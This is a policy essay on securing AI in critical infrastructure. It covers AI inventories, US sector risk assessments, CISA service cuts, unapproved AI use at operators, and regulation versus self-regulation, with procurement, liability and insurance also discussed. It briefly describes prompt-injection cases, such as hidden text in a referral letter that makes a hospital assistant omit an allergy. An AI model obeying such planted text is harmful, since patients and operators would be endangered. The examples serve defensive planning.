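An agency could phone a random sample of hospitals or utilities and ask them the three questions. If 20 out of 50 could answer all three, the estimated rate would be 40%, give or take about 14 percentage points. To reliably detect a rise from 40% to 50%, the agency would need nearly 400 operators in each round. It would also have to check some answers on site, because managers may not know about every AI system in their buildings.

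### The tools in use

Publishing guidance is the cheapest way for governments to make operators aware of the risks. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators, based partly on a review of how each sector uses AI. A guide like this can describe the common attacks, but a hospital still has to work out which apply to its own systems.

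Sector risk assessments are more specific. Ireland's cyber agency, NCSC-IE, based its *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) for public bodies on a literature review, a survey of officials and interviews with some of them. The assessment describes likely attackers and the assets at risk, with scenarios for each stage of a system's life. In one scenario, spies tamper with a water provider's AI system shortly before the provider retires it, and false readings hide contaminated water.

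Only 12 of the 77 people invited to take the Irish survey answered, and they were probably more interested in AI security than those who did not. Nine of the 12 had policies and some basic security controls. All but one were worried about staff using AI tools without permission. Respondents asked for, among other things, a checklist of essential controls and a list of approved tools, so even interested officials wanted short, specific advice.

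Joint exercises test whether people know whom to contact during an incident. In June 2024 CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident, in which more than 50 specialists talked through how they would respond. The participants came mainly from federal agencies and technology companies, so the exercise did little directly for operators such as rural hospitals.

Threat-sharing groups warn their members about new attacks. One of them, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, serves American state and local governments, many of which run water systems or hospitals. CISA's agreement with the nonprofit that runs the group, the Center for Internet Security, ended on 30 September 2025, according to *CISA Strengthens Commitment to SLTT Governments*. The group now charges for membership, which is likely to deter the smallest members first.

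CISA also offers these governments free scans, phishing tests and regional advisers. A scan can find an unpatched server but will not show that a planted document can mislead the AI assistant running on that server. An adviser can at least ask which documents the assistant reads.

### What the American sector assessments lacked

In November 2024, DHS issued a voluntary framework that divided responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure among cloud companies, AI developers, operators, public bodies and civil society. Operators could use it to decide what to ask of their suppliers.

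A month later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, published *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), a review of how well the government itself understood the risks. An October 2023 executive order had given the federal agencies that lead each sector 90 days to assess that sector's AI risks. Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments, covering the 16 sectors and one subsector. GAO checked each assessment for six steps.

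| Step | Assessments that completed it fully, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 |
| Identify the risks, including their likelihood and impact | 0 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 |
| Match those ways to particular risks | 0 |

Most assessments described how much harm an attack could do. Only one estimated how likely an attack was, and none combined likelihood and severity into a level of risk. The agencies therefore had lists of dangers and remedies but no basis for deciding what to do first.

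Suppose a water utility would lose $10 million if someone took over its pump controls and $200,000 if someone manipulated its billing assistant. The pump attack would cost 50 times as much, but if its yearly chance is 1 in 1,000 and the billing attack's is 1 in 4, the expected losses are $10,000 a year for the pumps and $50,000 for the assistant. The utility might still protect the pumps first because people could get hurt, but it would know that the assistant has the larger expected financial loss.

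The agencies blamed the short deadline and a lack of data on AI uses and risks. GAO also found that DHS had not asked for likelihood in its template. The lack of data was a real obstacle, though the agencies could still have ranked attacks by difficulty. DHS revised the template in August 2024 but only partly fixed the omission, and its November framework also covered impact but not likelihood.

GAO recommended that DHS fix its guidance quickly. DHS agreed and planned to finish by 31 March 2025, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. As of February 2026, DHS expected to finish by 31 March 2027, two years late, because a federal policy review had paused the work. The president also revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, ending the requirement to repeat the assessments every year.

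### The 2026 cuts at CISA

In late August 2026 CISA stopped offering six free assessments that its regional staff had carried out for infrastructure operators. According to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, three dealt with ransomware, incident handling and reliance on suppliers. The other three covered an operator's cyber resilience and infrastructure more generally.

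CISA said it was removing redundant services and pointed operators to its Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a set of security practices. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* that workload concerns prompted the decision. Tatyana Bolton of the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group for companies that secure industrial systems, told Geller that budget cuts had "forced CISA into a corner".

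Both explanations could be true, since six reviews with similar-sounding purposes may well have overlapped. But a published list of goals is a poor substitute for a visit. A utility that does not know its new control software includes AI will not learn this from the goals, whereas a visitor going through its suppliers might discover it. Healey (2026) argues in *CISA, Market Failures, and the End of Free Cyber Assessments* that the government must replace the assessments with something better. The number of attacks the assessments prevented is hard to estimate, because operators who asked for one were probably already more careful than average.

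*Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that CISA has lost about a third of its staff under President Trump. The administration asked Congress to cut $495 million from the agency's budget, and Congress cut about $300 million. The president's proposal for 2027 would give CISA about $2.49 billion, $386 million less than in 2025. The acting director says hundreds of new staff will join soon, but Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council told McKay that the 2027 proposal would cut most or all of the remaining field support for operators.

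CISA also ended its weekly vulnerability bulletin on 28 September (Kovacs, *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*, 2026). This probably matters less to small operators, which could do little with a long weekly list of flaws. More services may change, because the agency plans to review them over a year as part of its October strategy (DiMolfetta, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, 2026). Five members of the House Homeland Security Committee have asked GAO to study the agency's staff cuts, saying that Congress knows too little about them (Geller, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*, 2026).

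### What operators know and do

The best figures on practice come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The research company Ipsos surveyed a representative sample of British organisations for it between August and December 2025. Among businesses, 31% were using, adopting or considering AI. Of those, 24% had security practices for AI, or about 7% of all businesses. A third had no plans to introduce any, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

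These figures describe businesses in general, so a shop considering a chatbot counts as much as a power company. Almost half of businesses said AI was not currently relevant to them, according to Wired-Gov's *Government publish the cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*. Some may be wrong, because suppliers add AI features to ordinary software.

An older figure is better but covers a different group of firms. In 2024, DSIT's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* reported that 47% of organisations using AI had no AI-specific security practices. According to IFF Research (2025), which carried out the underlying survey, 68% of the businesses surveyed already used AI and the rest planned to. The newer survey also includes firms that are only considering AI, so the two figures do not show that firms have become less careful.

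For an American study, the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, collected reports in 2026 from chief information security officers in defence, energy, health, finance and information technology. The officers answered the same four questions about gaps in security and policy. The alliance used AI tools to identify eight points that all five sector reports shared. Its president, Larry Clinton, does not say how many officers took part.

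The officers in every sector said their organisations were adopting AI faster than they could govern it, even where governance programmes were mature and well funded. They said most of the risk comes from what surrounds the model, such as its permissions, tools and data connections. They also said that smaller organisations, including rural health providers and mid-sized utilities, cannot manage these risks alone (Clinton).

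The first finding is fairly credible, because security chiefs gain little by admitting that they have fallen behind. The point about small organisations is second-hand, since every participant worked for an enterprise that already runs AI on a large scale. The participants also preferred incentives to uniform mandates, which is the alliance's own policy position.

### AI that nobody approved

An operator's list of approved systems can leave out much of the AI its staff use. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 32 senior managers and technical leaders at 27 Australian energy, water and communications operators, held between December 2025 and April 2026. Participants at 26 of the 27 operators described unapproved AI use as common. The other operator had blocked unapproved tools soon after ChatGPT became popular.

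Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft reports, summarise regulations or write code. They rarely meant harm. They had deadlines, the tools were on their phones, and approved alternatives arrived late or could do less. Some staff had uploaded engineering drawings and confidential documents. At one operator, software that monitors for sensitive data leaving the network raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Participants reported no major incidents.

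They also saw no unapproved AI agents, but they may have missed some. One participant said that staff built their own document-search assistants and that management heard of them only when someone wanted to share one. Administrators at some operators could install whatever they liked. A manager who relies on monitoring software will not see an agent on an employee's own laptop.

Suppliers cause part of the problem by switching on AI features in software that the operator has already approved. In that case no employee has broken a rule, and the security team may learn of the feature weeks later.

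Most operators preferred monitoring and training to blocking. Several participants feared that a ban would drive staff to personal devices, where nobody could see what they uploaded. Many operators offered an approved assistant instead, which reduced unapproved use but did not end it. The study relies on what managers knew and were willing to admit. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues also caution that hospitals and banks may differ.

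### Whether guidance changes behaviour

There is little direct evidence that guidance makes operators more secure. In DSIT's survey, 17% of businesses had heard of Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security scheme, but 24% had all five of the controls it requires. Many firms had evidently adopted the controls for other reasons, perhaps because an insurer or IT supplier told them to. The share of large businesses holding the certificate rose from 21% to 35% in a year. The scheme may have caused this rise, but so may well-publicised attacks, which firms told interviewers had made them take the risk more seriously.

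In a survey of 50 firms that sell AI security services, 92% knew the government's voluntary AI security code, but only half referred to it when creating or selling services. Pye Tait Consulting ran the survey between November 2025 and January 2026 for DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026). About half of the firms said that clients lose interest because they think their existing protection is enough or underestimate the danger. The firms have a commercial reason to say this, but the low figures for AI security practices among businesses support the claim.

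All 27 operators in the Australian interviews followed one piece of government advice, which was to block the Chinese AI system DeepSeek. It named a single product and a single action, and an administrator could carry it out in minutes. By contrast, advice to "manage the risks of generative AI" leaves operators to work out most of what to do. Operators' own staff training had a similar gap, covering sensitive data but rarely mentioning unapproved AI.

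An agency that wants better evidence could divide 800 small utilities at random into two groups. It would send every utility the same guide but phone only one group to help them list their AI systems. Six months later, it would ask everyone the three questions. The difference between the groups would show what the phone calls added and whether they justified the cost.

### Why small hospitals and suppliers are hard to reach

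James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis told McKay that many American water utilities have about 12 employees, one of whom looks after cybersecurity in their spare time. A small hospital or parts supplier can be in a similar position. Someone with two hours a week for security could need most of a month to get through a 40-page assessment and its companion guidelines. In the British figures, 76% of large businesses have a formal incident response plan, compared with 21% of those with fewer than ten staff.

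Small firms may also worry about the legal risk of asking for help. An American law that protected companies from liability when they shared threat data with the government lapsed in October 2025, and small utilities and manufacturers that had no in-house lawyers were left to work out the consequences (Axios, *CISA cuts risk exposing small businesses to cyber threats*, 2025). Congress later revived the protection for a limited period, so a firm should check whether it applies before sharing data.

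Suppliers are easy to miss because cyber law often exempts small firms and customers seldom check them. Only 15% of British businesses review the security risks posed by their immediate suppliers, though 48% of large businesses do. A hospital may therefore be the only organisation that asks the small company behind its scheduling software about AI.

Governments could reach more small operators through the people who already advise them. When DSIT asked businesses where they get advice on cybersecurity, 27% named an outside consultant or IT provider and 1% named the National Cyber Security Centre. A government that trained 200 IT contractors with 30 small clients each could reach 6,000 organisations. The contractors would need a reason to take part, since few clients will pay for an extra hour spent looking for AI.

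### An inventory to complete

An operator can answer the three questions in one page per system. The example is a hypothetical assistant that summarises referral letters at a small hospital.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System, supplier and purpose | Letter assistant from the records company; summarises referrals |
| Underlying model and host | A general-purpose language model on a cloud service; the supplier must announce changes |
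| Who approved it | Nobody; the supplier switched it on in a March update |
| What it reads, and who can add to that | Referral letters; any outside clinic can send one |
| What it can change or send | It writes summaries to patient records |
| Worst plausible attack | Hidden text in a letter makes it leave out an allergy |
| How hard the attack is | Easy: the attacker only has to send a letter |
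| How to work without it | Switch it off in the settings; doctors read the letters |
| Whom to call | The supplier's security line, the cyber agency and the health regulator, with numbers on paper |
| Last checked | Date and name |

To find the systems, staff can go through software invoices, suppliers' release notes and network logs of visits to AI websites. They should also ask colleagues which AI tools they use and promise not to punish honest answers. They can then check for gaps against NCSC-IE's list of assets, which includes AI agents, the accounts they use, and suppliers. Retired systems should stay in the inventory until someone has deleted the model and closed its accounts.

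A hospital that has time for only one page should start with a system that accepts material from outsiders and can change records or equipment. Someone should then call the numbers on the page, during the day and at night, to find out whether anyone answers.

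## Mandatory security rules or industry self-regulation

An operator that knows the risks may still decide that protecting its AI costs too much. Governments can require the protection or leave the decision to the operator, and most do some of both. Britain, for example, is preparing binding security duties for essential services, while its code of practice on AI security remains voluntary.

### What the market leaves undone

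A firm pays only part of the cost of an outage. Suppose a port uses an AI system to plan its crane movements, and an attack that stops the system for a week would cost the port £4 million and its customers £16 million. Safeguards costing £400,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of such an attack from 5% to 1%. They would save the port an expected £160,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to buy them. If the customers' losses are included, the expected saving is £800,000 a year, twice the cost of the safeguards.

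The security writer Bruce Schneier has long argued that markets will not solve this problem for connected devices, because neither the buyer nor the seller pays for the harm to third parties. Shipping companies that use the port may be able to demand compensation in their contracts, but households cannot negotiate with their water supplier. A stronger objection to mandatory rules is that they can also waste money. If the safeguards cost £1 million a year, requiring them would cost more than it saved, and regulators rarely have the figures to tell whether a rule is worth its cost. None of the 17 American sector assessments that GAO reviewed in 2024 included a calculated level of risk.

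Buyers find it hard to see how secure a product is. In 2001 Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, compared the market for secure software to the used-car market, where buyers who cannot recognise quality will not pay extra for it. A hospital choosing between two triage tools can compare their prices and accuracy but not how easily someone could fool them. The government could require suppliers to publish their security test results without setting a pass mark. This might be enough for a large hospital group with its own specialists, but a clinic that cannot interpret an attack success rate needs someone else to set a minimum standard.

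Competition can also weaken voluntary promises. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 lets the company, under certain conditions, adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, notes that leaders of the main AI developers are calling for a slowdown and for regulation. Since industries rarely ask for rules on their own products, Baird thinks this should end the debate about whether government needs to act. But established companies sometimes welcome rules that new rivals cannot afford, so their support does not show that a particular rule is good. Baird leaves the content of the rules to a bipartisan commission, though some steps, such as independent reviewers, should not wait for it.

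### What rules get wrong

Firms usually know their own systems better than an official does. The British minister who introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the House of Lords used this argument to explain why it would not cover every business, saying that firms know their customers and suppliers and "are best placed to protect themselves" (transcript in Westminster Brief). But knowing a system does not give a firm a reason to spend money on protecting it. Firms' knowledge also has more gaps than the argument assumes, since unapproved AI use was common at 26 of the 27 Australian operators in the interviews described earlier.

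Both mandatory rules and voluntary guidance can also go out of date. The US banking agencies left generative AI out of their model guidance partly because it changes so quickly, and the British minister admitted that the country's 2018 security regulations had fallen behind. FedScoop's *TSA pipeline cybersecurity under review* reports that the US Transportation Security Administration had no process for deciding when to update its voluntary pipeline guidelines. How specific the text is matters more than whether it is mandatory. A requirement that "no single false input may change the traffic lights" will probably last longer than one that two people must label every video clip.

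A more practical complaint about mandatory rules is the paperwork they create. *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze* (Flack, 2026) describes security chiefs who have to comply with overlapping British and European regimes. If one of a hospital's four security specialists spends all their time on forms, the hospital loses a quarter of its capacity to test anything. Merging the forms would solve part of this problem without removing the duties. Voluntary schemes also produce paperwork, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can involve a great deal of it without anyone testing the model by attacking it.

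Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, accuses the EU of overregulation and of demanding too much of high-risk systems. The cost of compliance falls most heavily on small firms. The European Commission's study estimated that maintaining a quality management system costs about €71,000 a year. That is 3.6% of revenue for a supplier with sales of €2 million, and less than 0.004% for one with sales of €2 billion.

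Governments can exempt small firms from security rules and sometimes still cover most of the market. The British Bill would cover only large and medium managed service providers, the companies that run other organisations' IT. These make up fewer than one in ten providers but earn about 97.6% of the revenue. The risk is that all of a city's hospitals could depend on the same exempt firm.

### American pipelines: from advice to orders

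The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees the security of American pipelines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity*, it had regulatory authority over them for two decades but relied on voluntary guidance for most of that time.

The TSA also had very few people to check whether anyone followed the guidance. Its pipeline branch had one full-time post in 2014 and six in the 2018 fiscal year, according to E&E News' *TSA’s oversight isn’t ensuring pipeline security, GAO reports*. Even with six posts, there were about 450,000 miles of pipeline per post, out of a total of more than 2.7 million. The pipeline case therefore shows only how voluntary rules worked with hardly any supervision, and a well-staffed voluntary programme might have done better.

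In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. They got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password, then encrypted office computers. Colonial shut the pipeline for about five days as a precaution, and many petrol stations ran dry. Before the attack, the TSA had offered the company a voluntary security review, but Colonial put it off.

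The TSA issued its first binding directive that same month, requiring certain operators to compare their practices with the voluntary guidelines, identify the gaps and report the results. A second directive in July required them to adopt specific protective measures, prepare a contingency plan and have their network design reviewed every year. GAO considered the directives important because the guidelines lacked key measures for reducing risk, so an operator could have followed them completely and still had serious gaps.

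The TSA kept most of the July directive secret for security reasons. Its administrator, David Pekoske, told a Senate committee that it would allow operators some flexibility, according to PubKGroup's *TSA, GAO, DOT Officials Testify About Infrastructure Cybersecurity*. Operators found it too rigid and objected that the TSA had written it quickly with little consultation. They also said that some of its measures suited office computers better than the equipment that controls valves and pumps. For instance, applying a patch within a fixed number of days can require stopping a pipeline.

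In July 2022 the TSA replaced its detailed instructions with required outcomes. Operators had to separate their control systems from their office networks, limit access, monitor for intrusions and patch according to risk. Each operator wrote its own plan, which the TSA approved, and the agency could inspect whether the operator followed it. The TSA had also extended the time limit for reporting incidents from 12 hours to 24.

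Industry was largely right about the method, but the revised directive was still binding, so the outcome does not support self-regulation. After 20 years of voluntary advice, operators had to submit plans that a regulator could reject.

It is less certain that the pipelines are harder to attack, since nobody has published a comparison of break-ins before and after the directives. ITPro's *TSA failed to meet pipeline cybersecurity recommendations, says US government watchdog* reports that by 2024 TSA had not acted on four of six cybersecurity recommendations from GAO. GAO also found that the directives did not match leading practices against ransomware, the kind of attack that stopped Colonial.

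The outcome-based approach could work for AI, but only if the operator's plan covers the AI system. For example, a pipeline company might use a model to detect leaks from pressure readings. If its plan covers the server but not the model, an inspector could confirm that the company followed the plan without learning whether false readings could hide a leak.

### The electric grid: industry drafts, the state enforces

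The rules for the North American grid were voluntary at first. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that utilities had broken the industry's own reliability rules, which carried no penalties. Congress responded in 2005 with a system in which the industry still writes the standards but a federal agency makes them binding.

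The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, runs the process under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC):

1. A team made up mostly of industry specialists drafts a standard and publishes it for comment.
2. Utilities, large customers and other groups vote in separate segments, so that the biggest utilities cannot outvote everyone else. The draft needs a two-thirds majority of the weighted vote.
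3. NERC's board adopts the standard and sends it to FERC.
4. FERC approves the standard or sends it back. It can order NERC to deal with a particular problem but cannot write the standard itself.
5. Regional organisations audit the utilities. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

In Canada, provincial authorities decide whether and how the standards apply.

FERC approved the first full set of binding cybersecurity standards in 2008. Regulators enforce them seriously. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million settlement over 127 violations by one utility, which the press identified as Duke Energy. The case also shows that a large company could break binding rules many times before it was penalized.

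The evidence on attacks is harder to interpret. Up to the end of 2024, no cyberattack was publicly known to have caused a blackout in North America, whereas attackers cut power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015. But North America had no such blackout before 2008 either. Local distribution networks, which NERC's standards mostly do not cover, have also had none. The standards may be effective, but attackers may also not have wanted to start a conflict with the United States.

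Attackers may also be inside the networks already. Carnegie Mellon University researchers argue that China is placing malware in American infrastructure for later sabotage, and that the United States needs a new framework for grid security. If they are right, the absence of blackouts is weak evidence of how many intruders the standards have kept out.

Letting industry draft the rules makes them workable, because the people who vote on a standard have to run control rooms under it, but the process is slow. In January 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write a standard for detecting intruders inside a utility's network. FERC approved the standard in June 2025, and control centres have until 2028 to comply, while some other sites have until 2030. A standard on poisoned AI models that took as long could be out of date before compliance was required.

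Companies that vote on the standards also have an interest in keeping strict rules off their own equipment. The standards put power plants into risk classes partly by size, and GAO warned in 2019 that nobody had properly evaluated the risk of a coordinated attack on many smaller sites. If 20 plants used the same AI forecasting service, an attacker might affect all of them through that supplier, even if each plant was classed as low-risk on its own.

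### The British Bill

Britain is moving towards binding rules indirectly. Its January 2025 code of practice covers AI systems, but the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would regulate essential services and their suppliers, would not make that code binding. The Bill would cover a hospital's AI mainly because the hospital depends on the computers that run the AI.

The existing regulations date from 2018 and cover energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with some online services. To these the Bill would add:

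- data centres above a certain size;
- companies that control large flows of electricity to or from smart appliances;
- large and medium managed service providers;
- "critical suppliers", which may be small firms, if regulators designate them.

The minister gave the example of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. A ransomware attack on it in 2024 delayed 11,000 appointments. The Bill would not cover car factories or most of the public sector. For businesses outside its scope, the government relies on measures such as the Cyber Resilience Pledge, which DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) invites them to sign. Signatories promise to make security a board responsibility, join a free warning service and require basic certification in their supply chains.

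Twelve regulators would enforce the new rules. They could inspect firms before an incident, impose higher fines and recover their costs from the firms they oversee. Recovering costs could help them avoid the staffing problem that weakened the TSA. Ministers could set common priorities for all 12 regulators and order a firm to take technical steps when national security is at risk. The detailed security requirements will come later, in secondary legislation.

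The opposition's Earl of Effingham complained in the Lords that AI did not appear to feature in the Bill at all. The government has since proposed an amendment on AI incidents. In SC Media UK's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, Grace Carter of the software company Elastic said that operators could still be responsible for AI whose underlying models they do not control. Her objection is fair if the operator has no right to documents or tests from the developer.

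#### Restricting risky suppliers

In August 2026 the UK government added a power to keep particular suppliers out of critical services. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, explains that a senior minister could order companies to stop buying from a supplier, restrict the use of its products, or remove equipment already installed. The power follows the law that Britain used to remove Huawei equipment from its 5G networks, but it is more secretive. The government would have to announce each order and its recipient, but not necessarily name the supplier. It could also forbid the recipient to discuss the order and, on national security grounds, skip consulting the supplier.

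The government has sensible reasons to keep these orders secret, since announcing one could warn a hostile state that Britain had discovered how it had gained access. But other operators using the same product would not learn of the order. A water company could spend a year installing a system that the government had already ordered a hospital to remove. Ministers would report to Parliament each year on the number of orders and the sectors affected, which would show how often they used the power but not whether they used it well.

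Carter also points out that the law does not define a high-risk supplier, so firms cannot easily prepare. An operator can at least record in its AI inventory how long it would take to replace each supplier's model. An order against a high-risk supplier is about trust in the supplier, and a company that nobody has banned could still sell a model that is easy to fool.

#### Where the Bill stands

Westminster Brief records that the government introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025. MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026) reports that it went to the House of Lords in June. In October peers defeated the government twice, voting for regular reviews of the law and for a register of foreign powers that pose a cyber threat.

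On 24 November the House of Commons rejected Amendment 108, one of the Lords' changes to the Bill, by 260 votes to 98, according to the vote-tracking site Ayes and Noes. The Bill is not yet law and returns to the Lords on 7 December. Firms will have time to adjust after it passes. In September, Louise Horton of the security company NCC Group expected the rules not to be fully in force until 2028 or 2029.

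A Lords committee on national resilience called the Bill a useful baseline with limited scope, and asked for wider regulation and enough resources for regulators to enforce it (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The Bill has been in development for more than five years, which supports the complaint that law moves slowly, though essential services were under older rules during that time rather than a better voluntary system.

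### The dispute at the end of 2026

In Europe the argument is about what postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules achieved. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has mainly gained time. That seems partly unfair, because the July regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component and moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements, which changes who has to do what. But Raposo is right that delaying a demanding rule does not make it easier to meet. The delay will have been useful if the missing standards arrive well before December 2027. If they are late again, providers will face the same problem and get less sympathy.

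The United States prefers voluntary arrangements. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes the administration as governing AI through cybersecurity, procurement and national security policy instead of creating a regulatory regime. Executive Order 14409 follows this approach, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine asks whether officials could use early access to models to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. Companies would feel obliged to comply with a soft mandate as they would with a regulation, but nobody outside could read it or appeal against it.

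Pressure for legislation is growing. In *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards*, Keith (2026) reported on 2 December that technology and policy experts wanted closer cooperation between AI developers and infrastructure companies. Cooperation would help a utility learn about a flaw sooner, but it would not settle who has to pay for the repair.

In a Carnegie Endowment study published on 3 December, Pendleton and colleagues argue mainly that the established methods for making critical technology resilient should be applied to AI now, before operators have built it so deeply into their services that changing course becomes too expensive. They address their recommendations to federal and state governments, companies and nonprofits, so much of the work could begin without Congress. They also argue that investment in AI has enough momentum to absorb the extra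 cost, but acknowledge that an American reflex against regulation is an obstacle.

The argument for regulating early is persuasive for equipment that lasts decades. A factory that installs an AI controller in 2027 may still have it in 2045. But early rules can be bad, as the first pipeline directives were. A government can reduce this risk by starting with measures that will be useful however the technology changes, such as a list of AI systems and a tested way of working without them.

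Pendleton and colleagues also stress that AI in turn depends on critical infrastructure for power, water and telecommunications. If a utility uses a cloud-based model to plan how it restores electricity after a blackout, and the blackout has also stopped the data centre, staff will not have the model when they need it. Pendleton and colleagues add that as AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in. The utility should therefore practise a restart without the model and count how many of its staff still know how to do it.

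### Procurement, liability, insurance and safe harbours

Governments can also influence firms without a general mandate. Each of these methods works best under particular conditions:

| Method | When it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Public procurement: security as a condition of the contract | The state buys much of what is sold, as with hospital software or traffic signals | Suppliers promise compliance and nobody checks |
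| Liability: the firm at fault pays for the harm | Investigators can trace the harm, and the firm can afford to pay | The cause is unclear, or the losses would bankrupt the firm |
| Insurance: safer firms get cheaper or wider cover | Losses are frequent, moderate and separate | One attack hits many customers at once |
| Safe harbour: certified firms get legal protection | Good practice is well established and easy to verify | Firms pursue the certificate instead of the security |

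The US Department of Defense has tried to improve security through procurement on a large scale. From 2017 its suppliers had to protect sensitive information to a set standard, but they mostly assessed their own compliance. In 2019 the department's auditors reported that the contractors they had examined were not consistently meeting the requirements. In November 2025 the department began writing a certification scheme into its contracts, which will require some suppliers to get an outside assessment. A city buying a traffic controller can apply this lesson by asking for the test records before it pays and keeping the right to run its own tests. Small hospitals have less bargaining power, but they could buy together.

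Companies can also lose money by making false promises to public buyers. In 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle US government allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses. The settlement did not establish that the allegations were true.

Liability leaves firms free to choose their own protection, so it copes well with changing technology, but the difficulty is proving who is responsible. If someone plants an instruction in a hospital's archive that makes its AI assistant leave out a patient's allergy, the hospital, its supplier and the model's developer can all blame each other. The EU's revised product liability rules, for products sold after 9 December 2026, expressly cover software and make it easier for victims to get evidence. But they compensate individuals for harm such as injury and damaged property,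 so a business that lost money in an outage would need another legal route. SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill* reports that British peers have considered making executives personally liable.

Insurers have trouble covering attacks that hit many operators at once, the risk that worries governments most. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance a year of losing £1 million to an attack on their AI. If the attacks are independent, an insurer covering them all can expect about ten claims a year, or £10 million. If all the hospitals use the same model and fail together once in a century, the average is still £10 million a year, but the insurer has to find £1 billion at once. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London market has required its insurers to exclude the most serious state-backed cyberattacks from standard cyber policies.

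*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for the US government to help build a market for AI insurance, which could speed up AI adoption. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes requiring insurers to estimate the cost of severe AI risks, as they are already required to do for hypothetical terrorist attacks. The estimates would be rough, but they would show which losses private insurers will not cover. The state will probably have to pay for those losses, which gives it a reason to require protection in advance.

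Insurance data can also mislead. The British minister told the Lords that organisations with the Cyber Essentials certificate are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. The scheme may explain some of that difference, but careful firms are also more likely to get certified.

Several American states offer companies safe harbours. Since 2018 Ohio has given companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework. In 2025 Texas passed a law that shields small firms with such programmes from punitive damages. These laws cost the states little and reward firms that could not afford a long court case.

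Legal protection for firms with adequate security would be harder to design for AI, because few frameworks yet specify how much resistance to attack is enough. A firm that has a management certificate but hasn't tested its model should not get the same protection as one that has tried to break its own system. The state could tie the protection to test results for the installed version, and withdraw it if the firm changes the model without retesting or conceals an incident.
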